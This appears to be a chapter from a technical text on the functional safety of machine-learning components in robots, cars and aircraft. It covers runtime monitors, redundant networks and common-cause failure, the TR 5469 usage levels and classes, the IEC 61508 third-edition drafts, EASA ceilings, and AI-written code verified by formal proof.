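The scanner can protect people without recognising them because a simple sensor can detect anything closer than 2 m, which is a safe substitute for detecting a person. Many functions have no such substitute. For example, a monitor that keeps a car from passing a red light needs the colour of the light as an input. A second camera could provide it, but interpreting the image would again require a learned component. A radio transmitter on the signal could also provide it, but would restrict the car to junctions that have one.

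Speed makes simple rules less useful too. A car at 31 m/s that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs

31 × 0.5 + 31² / (2 × 7) ≈ 84 m

to stop. If it braked for any object within 84 m, it would brake for signposts on bends and for cars in the next lane. The monitor would have to work out which objects are in the car's path and where they will move, and this is what the learned component was for. Conventional emergency braking avoids the difficulty by acting late, so it may only soften a crash. It is still worth having, and after the Tempe crash Uber left Volvo's system switched on.

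Some monitors check the learned component's inputs or outputs instead of the outside world. For the altitude network, a monitor could easily reject a recommendation above the aircraft's maximum altitude. For images, TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. A picture of a kneeling worker would pass a limit on pixel brightness even if the training data contained no kneeling workers, because each of its pixels has an ordinary brightness.

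The monitor may itself be a learned component, for example a smaller network that predicts when the main one is wrong. Developers then have to justify how independent the two are. They also have to train the smaller network on known mistakes, so it may not recognise a new kind of mistake. TR 5469 contains no measured detection rates, but it lists what developers should consider: which faults a monitor detects, how these faults become visible in operation, how well different monitors perform, and which intervention would help.

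The earlier estimates for version B show how good a monitor would have to be. With independent misses, the detector caused 0.000036 dangerous events per hour with a person in view. A monitor could bring this below the SIL 2 limit if it overlooked fewer than 1 in 36 of these events. With misses in runs, the estimate was 9 per hour, so the monitor would have to overlook fewer than 1 in 9 million, which would make the detector almost irrelevant to safety.

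### Redundant networks

Designers may prefer to share the integrity level between two learned components. ISO 26262 allows them to split an ASIL D requirement into two redundant ASIL B requirements if the elements that implement them are sufficiently independent. They can also assign the full ASIL D to one element and ordinary quality management to the other, which resembles the division in version C.

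Two networks rarely meet the independence condition. Suppose 99 per cent of workers are easy to detect, and each of two networks misses 1 in 10,000 of them. The other 1 per cent kneel behind boxes, and each network misses half of those. Suppose also that the networks' errors are independent within each group.

| | Calculation | Share of workers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.51% |
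| Both, if all errors were independent | 0.0051 × 0.0051 | 0.0026% |
| Both, in fact | 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.5² | 0.25% |

The second network only halves the number of missed workers, and a third would halve it again. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published this model in 1985 for conventional programs. In general, if θ is the chance that a network misses a worker in a given situation, the chance that both networks miss is the average of θ² over all situations, which equals the square of the average of θ plus its variance. Redundancy therefore helps less when the difficulty varies more between situations.

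Measurements on conventional software support the model. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, 23 of the versions failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. But at least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as if the versions had failed independently. The visual puzzle in *Humanity's First Exam* that 15 of 18 models failed suggests a similar effect in learned components, though it is a single example.

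TR 5469 recommends diversity to reduce common-cause failures. Different teams could use different training data, labelling rules, types of model and sensors. Different sensors are probably the most effective measure for the robot, because a laser scanner does not depend on what a worker is wearing. Data from different teams helps less if both teams photograph only people in vests.

The report also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common failures. Simulation can find shared weaknesses, but it can rule them out only for the situations simulated. According to IEC's summary of the changes, Part 2 of the third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on common cause failures and on diagnostic functions.

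### The cost of stopping

If each unnecessary stop in the example takes 30 seconds, the machine loses 100 minutes of production a day with version A and 29 with version C. A stricter monitor would increase the loss, and workers may then switch the monitor off. In 2006 the HVBG, a federation of German accident insurers, estimated that workers bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, at least some of the time. Uber also added its one-second delay before emergency braking because it feared false alarms.

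A monitor can also make the learned component pointless. In TR 5469, a "safety cage" is an architecture that confines a learned component to a safe range of actions. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too simple, the component ends up imitating the limiter. If the scanner in version C always stopped the arm at 2.0 m, slowing the arm beforehand would make the stops gentler but would not prevent any of them.

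The monitor must act while it can still reach a safe state. If a driverless forklift moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and has a monitor that needs 0.5 s to react, the forklift travels 2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 3 m before it stops. A monitor that waits until an obstacle is 2 m away therefore acts a metre too late. Control engineers can calculate in advance the positions and speeds from which the vehicle can always stop in time. These calculations assume the worst case, so they also exclude many situations that would have ended safely.

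Stopping may be dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false alarm risks being hit from behind, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Such systems need a conventional backup that can take over, even if it works less well than the learned component. EASA suggests using a monitor that checks the learned component's output and hands control to the backup when necessary. Applicants may use this arrangement to compensate for incomplete explanations or incomplete learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. They may have to show that the backup is independent of the learned component.

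### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how much influence the AI has on the safety function. The examples in the table apply its definitions to the robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can decide automatically | Version B's detector triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot decide automatically | A model reports signs of brake wear |
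| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool drafts the rule C2 |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool drafts the software for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Version C's camera changes how often the scanner has to stop the arm |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer counts finished parts |

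It also divides AI technology into three classes.

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods achieves it.

The requirements depend on both the technology class and the usage level. Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level. Class II technology needs an additional set of requirements at levels A1 to C. No adequate methods were known for class III technology at those levels when the report came out in January 2024. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes because separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function. A model may continue learning in operation only at level D.

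Neural networks can fall into different classes, and so can the parts of one component. For example, the libraries that run a network may be class I while the trained model is class II or III. The ACAS Xu networks are good candidates for class II, because engineers can compare them with a table and prove some of their properties. Version B's detector is harder to classify. Its developers could cite data requirements and tests as the additional methods, but an assessor may object that these do not achieve the risk reduction SIL 2 requires.

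A use belongs to level C only if the AI's failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. An AI can raise that risk without changing the safety system. Suppose a chemical reactor has a shutdown system that fails once in 200 demands, and operators trigger it once every five years. It then fails when needed about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller runs the reactor closer to its pressure limit and triggers the shutdown four times as often, the shutdown system fails when needed about once in 250 years.

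Version C passes this test more easily. Its safety function already works under the hourly target, and the scanner's distances are safe even if the model never slows the arm. Its developers would still need to argue that the model is class II, or keep it from affecting the scanner's workload, which would defeat the model's purpose.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The current edition (2010) advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and has no rules for learned components. The third edition adopts the three classes and calls each a "software technology class". IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 (general requirements) and its draft of Part 3 (software) describe the scope differently.

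| Class | Scope in the draft of Part 1 | Scope in the draft of Part 3 |
|---|---|---|
| I | "does apply to software algorithms of software technology class I" | Applies to "software technology class I" |
| II | Applies "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440" | Lists "software technology class II and III", with no condition |
| III | Not mentioned in the scope clause itself | Included in the same phrase as class II |

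Read literally, Part 3 covers class III software without further conditions, which contradicts Part 1 and makes little sense for technology that, by definition, has no adequate methods. This is probably a drafting error, because the sentence in Part 3 runs two phrases together and has no verb for classes II and III.

A note in Part 1 mentions class III, but only to say that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs such software. A supplier could therefore offer a SIL 3 computer for version B's detector. The level would describe how rarely the computer fails, and the detector would still miss the same workers as it would on any other computer.

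Voting on Parts 1, 2 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC had not published them by early December. IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1 lists a clarification on AI in the scope but does not give the final wording for each class. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, written before the vote, gave early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Class II also depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a multi-part technical specification intended to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. Its collection of examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when the period for votes and comments ended on 11 April 2026. If the standard is published first, manufacturers may have a rule that admits class II components before they have all the documents needed to follow it.

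### Regulators' ceilings

The drafts of IEC 61508 restrict learned components by class and set no maximum SIL. Aviation bodies set explicit ceilings.

| Body | Highest level for a learned component | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 of its concept paper | DAL C in aircraft; SWAL 3 or AL 4 in air traffic systems | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| SAE International and EUROCAE, ED-324/ARP6983 | DAL C in aircraft; SWAL 2 or AL 3 in air traffic systems | Draft |
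| FAA | No general ceiling, but a preference for starting at levels such as DAL D | Decisions case by case |

SWAL and AL are scales for air traffic software, and lower numbers are stricter on both. EASA treats SWAL 2 and AL 3 as equivalent to DAL C when assigning most of its objectives, but it accepts learned components at DAL C and excludes them at SWAL 2 and AL 3. A developer of air traffic software could therefore follow the joint standard at a level that EASA would not initially accept.

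EASA says it set its ceiling because experience with its guidance is limited and there are no accepted methods for meeting some demanding objectives at the highest levels. It intends to review the ceiling as experience grows.

The ceiling applies to the learned component and not necessarily to the whole function. Under ARP4754, the aviation guideline for complete systems, designers can build a DAL A function from one element at level A and an independent one at level C. A conventional monitor at DAL A could therefore supervise a network at DAL C, and EASA's wording seems to allow this. But EASA forbids reducing the level of items within the learned component, so designers could not put two networks inside it and claim a lower level for each.

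In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and invited comments until 12 August. Neither the announcement (EASA, 2026) nor EASA's summary of its November 2025 regulatory proposal mentions a change to the ceiling. According to Aviación al Día, the November proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them.

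mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that a system which demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. If EASA adopted this and kept its ceiling for learned components, they might be allowed in some functions that now need DAL B. The argument for the reduction is that an aircraft without the system may be less safe, but the applicant would need good evidence of the benefit before the system had flown much.

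### Conventional logic written by AI

AI can also help to write a safety function without being part of it. An engineer specifies what the program must do, and an AI model writes the code and a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. A much smaller program, called a proof checker, then verifies every step of the proof. The engineer does not have to trust the AI, because the checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

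For C2, the statement to prove might be that `run_enable` is false whenever R2 requires a stop, for every possible scan and speed. The proof is short, but attempting it can expose gaps. For example, `near` is the smallest value in a list of distances, and an empty list has no smallest value. This missing case would not be visible in a trained network. Before the proof can succeed, someone has to decide what the controller does when the scanner reports a valid scan with no distances.

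Until recently, proving that code meets its specification took too much expert work for most products. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI models can now do much of this work, which makes the method practical for far more software. If the code contains a bug that violates the specification, no valid proof exists until someone fixes the bug.

The result is conventional logic, so it can be traced in the usual way. Each line of code can be linked to a requirement, coverage analysis can find a forgotten service mode, and a change to the brake can be traced to specific numbers in the program. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) takes the view that AI tools may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A checked proof would be a strong form of such verification, though only for the properties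 it covers. According to IEC's summary of Part 3, the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements for software tools used in development and clarifies those on formal methods. Developers who use AI in this way would probably have to meet both sets of requirements.

People still have to check the statement that the AI proved. If it covered only valid scans, the proof would be correct, but the arm might keep moving with the scanner unplugged. The proof also assumes that the compiler and the processor work as modelled, and that the scanner really measures distances. If the specification contained the wrong walking speed, the program would have the same error, even though it was proved to meet the specification.

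The method suits interlocks, speed monitors, communication software and controllers based on known physics. It might also replace some learned components that imitate existing algorithms, if AI can write conventional versions that need less memory or computing power. TR 5469 mentions a related route, in which a person extracts knowledge from a trained model and reimplements it as traditional software.

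It cannot cover tasks that nobody can specify, such as predicting whether a pedestrian will step into the road or recognising that a police officer is waving traffic through. An AI model could write a conventional program, perhaps a good one, to detect people in version B's pictures. But to prove that the program finds every person, someone would first have to define a person in terms of pixel values.
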